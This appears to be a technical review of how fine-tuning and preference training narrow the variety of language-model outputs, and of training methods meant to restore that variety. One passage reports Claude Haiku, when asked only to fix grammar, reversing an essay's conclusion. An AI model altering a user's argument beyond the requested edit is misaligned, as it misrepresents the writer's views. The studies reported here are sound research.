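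Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a pattern but not introduce one. Their repetition experiment shows this is too strong, and a rough calculation suggests one process could explain both results. With all parameters updated, a single river example raised rivers from 57% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by about seven. Suppose each copy of a sandwich example multiplies the odds of a sandwich by the same factor, starting from a probability of one in 10,000. One copy would raise the probability to 0.07%, which a hundred samples would almost certainly miss. Five copies would raise it to about 59%.

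The starting probability is a guess, and the multiplier was smaller on the other topics, ranging from 0.8 to 3.5. But the calculation shows why a rare answer can seem impossible to teach when it only needs more examples to overtake the answer the model already favoured.

In the full fine-tuning runs, adding the food metaphors lowered the favourite comparison's share on all five topics, even though the model never copied them. Rivers fell from 57% to 39%, and photographs, the favourite for nostalgia, from 79% to 32%. The model's comparisons seem to have become more varied. Fortier and colleagues suggest that more diverse fine-tuning data might not solve the problem, but these figures are modest evidence that it could help. They come from single runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

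### Numbers the base model did not favour

Random numbers are a harder case for the view that training only amplifies. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of fifteen models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. Ansari calculated the probability of every possible answer instead of sampling. For each number, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model would then stop, and added the results for spellings with and without a leading space. Including the probability of stopping prevents an answer of 17 from also counting as an answer of 1.

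The distance from an even choice among $N$ numbers is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|P(n)-\frac{1}{N}\right|.$$

The measure is zero when every number is equally likely and cannot exceed 0.967 for numbers from 1 to 30. Instruction tuning increased it in all fifteen pairs. For Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 0.135 to 0.966, and the model's probability of answering 17 rose from 3%, slightly below an even share, to 99.96%.

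Only three of the fifteen models kept the same favourite number after tuning. This figure overstates the change, because several base models hardly had a favourite. Olmo 2 7B's favourite, 19, had a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for an even choice. The three base models that gave 17 a probability of at least 15% are the informative cases. In Qwen3 8B, tuning raised the probability of 17 from 20% to 96%. In Qwen3 1.7B, it lowered the probability of 17 from 18% to 0.04% and gave 15 almost all of the probability. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the probability of 17 fell from 15% to 0.3%.

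Pure sharpening cannot produce those last two results, because it never changes which answer is most likely. Tuning must have added information that the base model's probabilities lacked, at least for the prompt Ansari used.

Some of that information was a general rule to avoid multiples of ten. On the range from 1 to 100, base models chose multiples of ten, excluding 100, 92% as often as they would have if every number were equally likely, while tuned models almost never chose them. Base models already chose the first and last numbers of a range less often than the others, and tuned models almost never chose those either. Ansari suggests that the tuning data may reflect people's habits when choosing numbers that look random, but couldn't check this because the data aren't public.

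On short ranges, the results look much more like amplification. For numbers from 1 to 10, the favourite was 7 in 11 of 16 tests of base models and 28 of 33 tests of tuned models. From 1 to 5, both kinds of model usually favoured 3. Tuning seems to preserve a favourite that base models widely share, and its effect seems less predictable when their preferences are weak or differ.

### Amplified or installed favourites

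Stronger evidence for amplification comes from a larger set of everyday choices. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares the answers of 105 language models in 96 categories and finds the most common answer in each. Base models already ranked that answer first among about six popular candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In Olmo 3.1 32B, SFT left the share of categories where it ranked first at 68% but raised the answer's share of the candidates' total probability from 44% to 58%.

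SFT also produced the largest shift towards the other models' answers. Olmo 3.1 32B's distance from them fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 after SFT, 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after reinforcement learning. This distance measures homogenization across models, but the variety among Olmo's own answers fell along with it. As with Olmo's embedding distances, part of the drop at SFT comes from the model learning to answer at all.

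For about a third of categories, the popular answer was not the base model's first choice among the candidates. The most common metaphor can also change during training. When Fortier and colleagues gave Olmo 3's base model an assistant-like opening, it compared time to a thief in 85% of its samples. All the answers they print from the trained Olmo 3 checkpoints compare time to a river.

A base model's favourite answer, however, depends heavily on context. In another test by Fortier and colleagues, 82% of answers were river comparisons when the prompt contained three well-known metaphors. With three less conventional metaphors, that fell to 27%, and most of the other answers were spread over 26 different comparisons. The researchers suggest that a base model may contain several competing favourites and that fine-tuning may determine which one appears. In their preliminary analysis, how often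 a comparison occurs in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which one became the favourite.

This also weakens the case that tuning installs new number preferences. Ansari gave base models two worked examples, with the answers 4 and 9, and gave tuned models a chat prompt whose reply already began with "Answer:". A base model might favour a different number in the chat format, and calculating its probabilities there would take little compute. If Qwen3 1.7B's base version switched from 17 to 15, tuning would have brought out an existing preference. If it still favoured 17, the case that tuning installed the preference would be much stronger.

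On present evidence, most favourites in ordinary language are base-model preferences that tuning has amplified. Numbers chosen from long ranges are the clearest exception. This would make sense if tuning acts on whatever differences are present. A base model already strongly prefers some metaphors to others, and tuning can strengthen those preferences. When the base model gives the options almost equal probability, a few examples in the tuning data or chance differences between samples could decide which one becomes the favourite.

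### What remains for preference training

Suppose that after SFT, a model compares time to a river 90% of the time. If developers sample two of its metaphors and ask a rater to choose, 81% of the pairs will contain two river metaphors, 18% will contain one and 1% will contain none. A rater who loves unusual metaphors can choose one over a river metaphor only in that 18%. A filter that drops labels favouring the less likely response would mostly remove that preference from the data. Pairs from other models would give raters more to choose from, but WPO would give the unusual metaphors less weight.

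The effect also depends on which model supplies the likelihood. A filter that uses the SFT model's probabilities preserves the answers that SFT made most likely, whereas a bonus for likelihood under the base model can counteract them. In Qwen3 1.7B, for instance, such a bonus could help restore 17, the base model's most likely answer. The answers would become more typical of pretraining text, and perhaps more varied for a while, until 17 dominated.

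Selecting SFT data by likelihood may be riskier than weighting preference pairs, because it happens while the model still has most of its variety. If each example multiplies the odds of what it contains, a dataset chosen by GRAPE would repeatedly raise the odds of outputs the base model already favours. It would also discard the unusual examples that seemed to weaken the model's usual patterns even when it didn't copy the examples themselves.

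Changing preference training alone would leave much of the loss in place. On the Instruct route, Olmo 3 lost 66 points of variety, 23 of them from DPO. On the Think route, DPO removed only 4 points, which reinforcement learning then restored. These figures are for DPO without an explicit likelihood filter. A one-sided filter could increase the loss at that stage, particularly in a model that still had a lot of variety after SFT.

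## Measurements of released models and of people who write with them

Only a few developers publish the checkpoints needed to compare a model at different stages of training. For most chatbots, researchers can only sample the finished model, so they can measure how much its answers vary but learn much less about why.

### Similarity within and across chatbots

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and picked 100 of them as a test set. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

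Answers from different models were also similar, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. For each request, Jiang and colleagues then pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, found the 50 most similar answers, and counted how many models had written them. The 50 answers came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinct way of answering.

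Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the comparison with random pairs, which Jiang and colleagues describe as only a reference for the scale. Their stricter baseline is pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of those pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

Part of the effect remains after this comparison. When Jiang and colleagues used min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs from the same model still exceeded 0.8, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Even if every pair that shared an idea exceeded 0.8, between 43% and 52% of all pairs would have to share one to reach 61%. Some of those pairs probably score lower, so the true share would be higher. This estimate is loose because the two sets of figures come from different collections of models and requests,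 but it suggests that models often repeat ideas as well as formats.

The best-known figure in *Artificial Hivemind* plots the time metaphors in two dimensions, where they seem to form two groups, about rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in their own data, and one clustering method produced 22 to 41 clusters per topic. They also labelled 2,150 of the original study's metaphors, from 43 models, and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the original models used rivers even more often than the newer models, which used them in 80.5% of metaphors.

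Newer models are no more varied on the original measure. Across twelve topics and fifteen recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the average similarity between outputs from the same model was 0.805.

Neither study compares models with people. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a group of people might favour it heavily too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts online, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers and didn't use them. The count of eight models per group also has no human comparison, but it can be compared with complete mixing, in which 50 answers would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to what we would see if each model had its own distinct style.

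### One-word answers and a human comparison

*The One-Word Census* counts exact word matches instead of using embeddings. It asks each model to name a member of a category in one word, eight times per category. Across 105 models, oak made up 95% of the answers for trees and hammer 95% of the answers for tools. One answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and the median share for the top answer was 58%. When the prompt was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

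The census scores each answer by how rare it is among the other models' answers. If they gave $N$ answers in a category, $n_a$ of which were $a$, then the score of $a$ in bits is

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n_a + 1}{N + V},$$

where $V$ is the number of distinct answers. An answer that makes up a quarter of the total scores about 2. Averages ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conformist model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

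The census compares models with people in 20 categories, using an older survey in which participants listed as many members of each category as they could. It counts only the first answer each person gave. The most common answer made up an average of 36% of people's answers and 69% of models' answers, and models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of people named oak as their first tree. Among people, 14% named orange as their first fruit, but models gave it in only 3 of 828 answers.

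The comparison isn't exact, because the participants were American undergraduates around 2004 and a model's eight answers aren't independent opinions. Counting only each model's most frequent answer removes the second problem. On the 14 categories with full survey data, models then gave the equivalent of 2.2 equally common answers and people gave 8.9. The survey's wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

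The census includes models released up to early October 2026. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist over successive releases, while several recent Claude models moved away from the common answers. There was no clear overall trend when small and large models were analyzed separately. Reasoning had a more consistent effect. Of 25 models that let users turn it off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on, and the average score was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without. Some of a chatbot's conformity therefore depends on a setting that the provider chooses after training.

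Popular answers are not simply the most common words. Only 14 categories had a top answer from the models that was also the most frequent candidate in large collections of text. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in ordinary writing, but only 4 of 828 answers to the vegetable question were "potato". This is weak evidence against a preference for likely text, because a model's probabilities depend on the question as well as on how common a word is.

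Even when models give less common answers, they tend to give the same few. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. In an earlier round with 44 models, a request for an unusual fruit produced durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%.

### The names of fictional characters

Stories show the same pattern in longer text. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German with 20 models. Each story had to incorporate five pictograms, and the researchers compared eight ways of choosing the characters' names. When a model named its characters freely, its most common name went to more than a fifth of them on average.

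To measure repetition across a whole collection, the researchers calculated the probability that two randomly chosen characters have the same name. If name $i$ appears $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, this is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N - 1)}.$$

The average was 7.3%, about what one would expect from a writer who used only 14 names, all equally often.

Elara, Elias and Leo were among the models' five most common character names in all four languages. In English, Spanish and German, none of the models' top five was among the five most popular names in birth or population registers. In French, Leo led both lists, with 16.6% of characters and 0.7% of births. The registers are better evidence of how unusual these favourites are than of how much of the repetition is excessive, because fiction writers may well reuse names more than parents do, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues have no matching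 set of human-written stories.

Telling a model to avoid its 20 most common names cut its top name's share to about 8%, but other names became common instead. Gemma 3 27B, for example, used Hemlock 44 times. The share of English names found in the American register fell from 52% to 20%, which suggests that the models were inventing names. Llama 3.3 70B seldom named characters until it received the list of forbidden names. It then used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times, so its stories became both more repetitive and less conventional.

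Such habits can come directly from fine-tuning examples. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A similar source could explain the word "serendipity". In the census, the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never gave that word in 199 attempts, while the SFT version gave it in 14% of its answers. The word became less common after DPO and reinforcement learning, so preference training can't have introduced it.

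### Originality before and after training

A model that repeats itself across responses could still be original compared with existing writing. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) measures this originality with a Creativity Index, which falls as more of a response matches text on the web. After RLHF, models' scores fell by an average of 30.1% when only word-for-word matches counted, and by 8.9% when passages with similar meaning also counted. The larger drop in the word-for-word score suggests that RLHF mostly made the phrasing more familiar. The paper's explanation is that the models learned styles that raters liked.

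West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on tasks where being predictable is a disadvantage. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four versions that had been trained further, three from Tülu 3 and one from Meta. In rock paper scissors, the opponent could see the model's probabilities for its next move and always played the move that beats the most likely one. In hide and seek, the opponent searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models.

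| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3 after all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT and DPO both made Tülu 3 easier to predict, and the remaining training stage changed little. In rock paper scissors, DPO increased predictability about twice as much as SFT did. This agrees with embedding measurements of the same model family, which showed large losses of diversity at the DPO stage.

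The trained models did better when they could see their earlier choices. When asked for ten random numbers in one answer, three of the four trained 70B models used the numbers from 0 to 10 more evenly than the base model did, but they did so partly by avoiding repeats. The base model's sequences most often contained three repeats, as truly random sequences of that length do, while the trained models' sequences most often contained none.

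West and Potts also ran a small poetry contest. Online raters compared four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, with five poems per topic from each of three 70B models. They judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate sets of comparisons. The base model wrote the poem rated most original on all four topics, but never the one rated most pleasant. Its top-rated coffee poem for originality was about adenosine and neurotransmitters, while the two trained models' poems printed beside it both mention aroma in the first line.

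The base model won all four originality contests, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the three models were equally likely to win. That is decent evidence for such a small test, but each contest depends on a model's best poem, which favors a model whose poems vary a lot in quality. The base model's poems had the lowest median rank for overall preference. Across the poems, preference was almost unrelated to originality, with a rank correlation of −0.08, compared with 0.34 for pleasantness. If labels for preference training come from similar judgements, training on them would do little to keep a model writing original poems.

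### Variety among usable answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured variety and quality together in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, because some of a base model's variety comes from failed outputs. They wrote 108 programming tasks that specify the input but not what the program should do with it, and sampled 32 programs per task from each model. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their results differed on any of those inputs.

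The simplest version of their score is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number sampled. Suppose a base model and a trained model are each sampled 32 times. The base model writes 8 valid programs, all distinct, and the trained model writes 28, of which 14 are distinct. The base model scores 0.25 and the trained model 0.44, even though half of the trained model's valid programs are duplicates.

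Shypula and colleagues compared preference-trained models with SFT models in the Llama and Tülu families. The preference-trained models scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of validity and diversity, but 1.31 standard deviations lower on diversity among valid programs alone. Although their valid programs were more repetitive, they produced enough additional ones to score higher on the combined measure. The finding is therefore compatible with narrowing among good answers.

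The researchers also scored variety by comparing pairs of programs. The published formula counts a valid program and a broken one as different, so a model that wrote the same valid program half the time and broken ones the rest of the time would score about 0.5, while one that always wrote the valid program would score zero. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments used the formula as written, some of the measured variety came from broken programs.

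On 100 story prompts, preference training again reduced variety overall but increased it when the measure accounted for quality. An automated judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the stories' quality. In the comparison by Tutone and colleagues, an automated judge favoured models' stories far more than readers did, so the quality adjustment for stories may partly reward the style that training produces. This problem doesn't arise for programs whose validity is tested by running them.

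The measure that matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who wants ten usable story ideas from ten requests benefits from fewer failures. A researcher generating thousands of programs can discard the broken ones automatically and may get more variety from a model that fails more often.

### Stories written with a model's ideas

People can choose, edit or ignore what a model suggests, so their finished writing could stay varied even if the suggestions are alike. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) tested this in a randomized experiment that asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Of these, 95 had no help, 100 could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories without knowing which writers had help.

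Access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, meaning suitability for readers and publication, by 9.0%. Access to one idea raised these ratings by 5.4% and 3.7%. The gains went mainly to people who had scored low on a separate creativity test. Those who had scored high wrote well-rated stories with or without the ideas.

The stories also became more alike, even though the writers received only opening ideas and wrote the stories themselves. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 points with up to five. These increases are small, but they equal about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among unassisted stories. More ideas did little to offset the effect, perhaps because GPT-4's ideas resembled one another.

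The raters couldn't see this loss because they judged stories one at a time. Preference data doesn't capture it either, since raters compare only two answers at a time.

### Essays written with base and tuned models

Doshi and Hauser used only one model, so their experiment can't separate the effect of model training from the effect of receiving any suggestions. Padmakumar and He (2023) come closer to separating the two in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, which compares essays on ten topics by people who wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned using human feedback.

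The researchers compared the main points of essays on the same topic using a measure of shared wording. The average similarity was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only InstructGPT's increase, about 8% over writing alone, was statistically significant. Both models contributed similar amounts of text, so heavier reliance on InstructGPT doesn't explain the result. This finding is the most direct evidence that a model's later training can affect the variety of people's own writing, though it doesn't show whether the supervised examples or the preference data were responsible.

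For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Of those 55, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves, including 12 who wouldn't use the model to write any of it. The rest, the heavy users, had it generate much of the text. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without access. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

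The difference in neutrality may partly reflect who chose to rely on the model. Access was random, but participants decided how much to use it, and those with no strong opinion might have been more willing to let the model write for them. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, but it would dilute any effect of heavy use.

A second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues removes the choice. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had revised in 2021 using an expert's comments, and gave the original drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Each model's version can therefore be compared with a human revision of the same draft, a comparison that *Artificial Hivemind* lacks.

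The students' revisions were small and moved the essays in different directions in an embedding plot, while the models' revisions were larger and mostly moved them in the same direction. The plot has only two dimensions, so it can exaggerate the uniformity, as with the time metaphors, but word counts show a similar pattern. General revisions by the models reduced pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, whereas the students changed the share of each word type by less than 5%.

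Even when the researchers requested only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. In one case, Claude Haiku was asked to correct the grammar of an essay, and it changed the claim that the benefits of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks into the claim that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. So even when people write a full draft first, a model may remove some of their voice and occasionally change their argument.

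Similar changes may already be affecting professional judgements. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. For each paper, detection software had classified one review as written by a person and one as generated by a model. The generated reviews gave scores about one point higher on average and focused less on clarity and significance. Differences between papers can't explain these results, because each pair of reviews covered the same paper, but reviewers who use a model to generate their reviews may also be more lenient or less careful than those who don't.

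### What comparisons of finished models leave open

Researchers know of no two released models that differ only in whether training gave more weight to likely responses. InstructGPT differs from GPT-3 in both training data and objective. Llama 3.1 Instruct also differs in both from the models West and Potts compare it with.

Two DeepSeek models allow a closer comparison because they share a base model. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the census's 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits on average and V3.2 scored 3.23. Later training can therefore leave a model's answers much more varied than its predecessor's. But V3.2 went through both continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, and the census doesn't show which mattered. The gap also shrank to about half a bit when the models had to give their most probable answer, so most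 of the difference was in how widely V3.2 sampled.

Similarity between companies' models is even harder to trace to one cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources and training on other models' outputs as possible explanations. A likelihood filter would push each model towards the answers its own reference model rates most likely, so different models would converge only if those answers were the same. The census suggests that they often are, since base models from separate developers already tended to rank the same answers first. Widespread use of such filters could therefore produce the observed similarity, but so could ordinary fine-tuning on similar examples, and samples from the finished models would look much the same in either case.

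## Training and prompting methods that limit narrowing

Researchers have tried to reduce narrowing at nearly every point where it arises, from the choice of preference pairs to the wording of the prompt. Many of the training methods reverse likelihood weighting by giving more weight to answers to which the model assigns low probability. This works only if something else stops the model from learning nonsense, which also has low probability.

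### A likelihood weight in reverse

The three coffee jokes show both the benefit and the danger. They had probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and raters liked them equally. Suppose the model can also produce 10,000 garbled jokes with a total probability of 0.1%, each with a reward 0.5 lower than a coffee joke's. A likelihood weight of strength λ on the chosen response raises the exponent on the prior to $1 + \lambda/\beta$, and an inverse weight lowers it to $1 - \lambda/\beta$. The table gives the best policy when β is 0.1.

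| Weight on each label | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | All garbled jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood weight, λ = 0.05 | 81% | 17% | 2% | About 0% |
| None | 70% | 25% | 5% | About 0% |
| Inverse weight, λ = 0.05 | 53% | 32% | 14% | 1% |
| Inverse weight, λ = 0.1 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 96% |

At λ = 0.1 the prior cancels out completely, so the good jokes become equally likely, as intended. Each garbled joke is still about 150 times less likely than a good one, but there are 10,000 of them, and without the prior they are no longer rare as a group. A developer therefore has to either reverse the weight only partly or reverse it only among answers that have passed a quality test.

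### Choosing a rare winner

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, test quality first. Their method, DivPO, keeps the DPO loss and changes which pairs go into it:

1. Sample a pool of responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put the responses that score close to the best in one group and those that score close to the worst in another. A setting ρ fixes how close, as a percentage of the range of scores.
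3. Take the rarest response in the good group as chosen and the most common response in the poor group as rejected.

When ρ is zero, this method is ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses. Rarity can be measured by low probability under the model, by infrequent words, or as judged by another language model. The low-probability measure is the reverse of a likelihood filter.

One test asked for a random person's first name, city of birth and job. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered with the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. After DPO on freshly sampled pairs, distinct values made up an average of 8.5% of the valid answers, compared with 54.1% after DivPO with the word-frequency rule. Nearly every answer was valid in both cases. Before either training method, the figure was 24.1%, but fewer than half of the model's 10,000 answers were valid, which raises the percentage because a smaller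 sample contains fewer repeats.

Every valid answer in that test had the same reward, so most of the pairs taught the model only to prefer rare answers. That preference is unusually safe when the answers are names and jobs. In a second test, the models listed five keywords for a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists had 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's but a 6.4% lower reward. For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen lists from the DPO model used 31 different words and included "witness" eleven times. DivPO's lists used 58 different words and had the same average reward.

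Lanchantin and colleagues then had the untrained Llama model write one-paragraph stories from the keywords. The number of distinct words rose from 708 with DPO's keywords to 814 with DivPO's at ρ = 30% and 921 at ρ = 50%. The average reward fell from 0.164 to 0.160 and then 0.153. Both DivPO scores were below the 0.161 for the untrained model's own keywords, so at these settings the extra variety erased the quality gain from preference training.

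In the keyword test, the same reward model sorted the training responses and graded the results. If the reward model cannot detect a certain flaw, rare responses with that flaw would enter training as good ones, and the evaluation would not detect the flaw either.

### Changing the objective

Slocum and colleagues leave the pairs alone and change the KL penalty. The penalty is the difference between two quantities: the policy's cross-entropy with the reference model, which is high when the policy gives answers the reference model finds unlikely, and the policy's own entropy, which is high when its answers are varied. Standard training gives both the coefficient β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own coefficient, written here as η:

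$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] + \eta\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\eta} \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\eta}\right).$$

With β at 0.1, standard training led the policy to give the answer preferred by 80% of raters 99.9999% of the time. Raising η to 0.2 lowers that figure only to 99.9%, and reaching 80% requires η = 1.

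Raising η acts like a higher temperature applied to whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens the probability distribution for each token separately, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. In one example, two short stories from a DPO model both had a doctor named Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the stories broke down into fragments of code. A model trained using Soft Preference Learning, with η set to twice β, produced mostly readable stories with doctors named Alanna and Emma Hughes.

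The method can lower the quality of the output. In the joke example, doubling η reduces the exponent on the prior to one half, as the inverse weight with λ = 0.05 does, but it also halves the influence of the reward. Garbled jokes then make up 14% of the output instead of 1%. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high settings, although the text rarely became nonsense. They also compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at raised temperatures, using nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Soft Preference Learning had the better trade-off on all nine, and on six when compared with more careful sampling rules.

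Plain DPO did best on easy and medium maths problems, but more varied answers helped on the hardest school problems. With 128 attempts at each of these, Soft Preference Learning outperformed DPO by 10%, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84. However, its models were less accurate on a single attempt, and most users make only one.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. At the closed-form optimum, a rare answer draws level with a common one once its reward lead is large enough, and Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) supplies exactly that lead. It picks a good response $z$ that the reference model finds likely, and replaces the reward of every other good response $y$ with

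$$r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

At β = 0.1, the second joke gets a bonus of about 0.10 and the third about 0.26, and all three end up at 33%. Garbled jokes don't count as good, so they get no bonus and stay rare. GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual responses, so an idea that can be worded in more ways still appears more often. If a model can word the river metaphor in a thousand good ways and the pickpocket metaphor in ten, giving every wording the same probability still produces the river metaphor about 99% of the time. The bonus also depends on the likelihood of the whole response, so among long answers it could become much larger than any difference in quality.

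### Counting each outcome once

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which works on outcomes and so avoids that problem. It offsets the probability multiplier that gives common outcomes larger updates. In each group of samples, IPS-GRPO divides an answer's reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. Suppose sixteen samples contain the first joke eleven times, the second four times and the third once, and each sample earns a reward of 1. The scaled rewards are about 1.5, 4 and 16 per sample, so the rewards for each joke total 16. The method also sets a minimum share, such as 10%, because a single lucky sample could otherwise dominate the update.

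Sinha and colleagues tested the method on puzzles with a known set of valid answers and measured the share of those answers that repeated sampling found. The share rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for block structures and from 10% to 61% for logical rules. In a search for drug-like molecules, the method found 1,580 distinct candidates above a demanding threshold, compared with 418 for an established method.

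These gains depend on group size. With only four samples, the smallest share an outcome can have is 25%, so the correction is crude, and the method recovered 17.6% of the causal graphs, hardly more than GRPO. With 16 samples, it recovered 33% to 44%, depending on the minimum share, and with 32, 26% to 35%. This irregular pattern suggests that a developer would have to tune both the group size and the minimum share for each task.

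Under the ideal version of the method, each outcome's final share is proportional to its reward. That can be a poor target, because five mediocre answers with a reward of 0.2 each would together appear as often as one excellent answer with a reward of 1. Sinha and colleagues warn that more diversity can preserve undesirable outcomes if the reward doesn't penalise them enough. The method also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. A program can do this for causal graphs, but jokes and metaphors would have to be grouped using imperfect labels.

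Inverse scaling does not help an answer that never appears in the group. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by storing one example of each kind of correct solution to a problem when training first finds it. The method then trains the model to imitate all the stored solutions to that problem with equal weight, however often each one appears in new samples.

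The experiments used three small models trained on five kinds of puzzle, including graph colouring and meal planning. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, the share of problems solved within eight attempts was 90% higher than with a standard variant of GRPO, and the effective number of distinct solutions was 1.9 times as high. Other diversity methods did well on individual kinds of puzzle but not across all five.

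Replay adds training updates, which might account for some of the improvement. When the researchers replayed solutions in proportion to how often training had found them, instead of equally, overall accuracy was about the same, but the model kept fewer distinct solutions. This suggests that replay in either form improves accuracy and that equal weighting also helps preserve variety.

Preserving the same variety with a stronger KL penalty reduced accuracy on average, though on two of the puzzles the starting model was already varied enough for the penalty to do better. Replay, however, can keep only solutions that sampling has found.

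### Rewards for being different

A developer can also reward the model directly for variety. DARLING multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, according to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), so an answer with no quality gets no reward. If the scores were added, a sufficiently strange answer could get a high total without being any good. Even with multiplication, high diversity can make up for mediocre quality. An answer that scores 0.4 for quality and 0.9 for diversity gets 0.36, more than the 0.27 for an answer that scores 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for diversity.

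Ismayilzada and colleagues introduced creative preference optimization in 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a way to align a model with preferences about several facets of creativity.

*Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MODA, which uses a threshold instead of a product. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different instruction such as "You are role 3", but no description of the role. An answer's diversity score is its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five, and this score counts only if a reward model rates the answer above a threshold for that prompt. The threshold is the lowest reward score among five answers from the original model, plus a fraction of the gap between their average and highest scores. Separate penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the roles. EVOL-RL's limit on the reward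 for novelty serves a similar purpose.

The table compares MODA with retrained versions of the other methods, using Qwen3 8B with its reasoning turned off. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests. The research ideas are titles and abstracts for possible future papers.

| Method | Embedding distance, open-ended requests | Accuracy | Embedding distance, research ideas | Quality, research ideas |
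|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.132 | 62.9% | 0.155 | 4.25 |
| DARLING, same data as MODA | 0.203 | 57.9% | 0.541 | 2.33 |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 66.2% | 0.233 | 3.96 |
| MODA | 0.482 | 73.2% | 0.176 | 3.96 |

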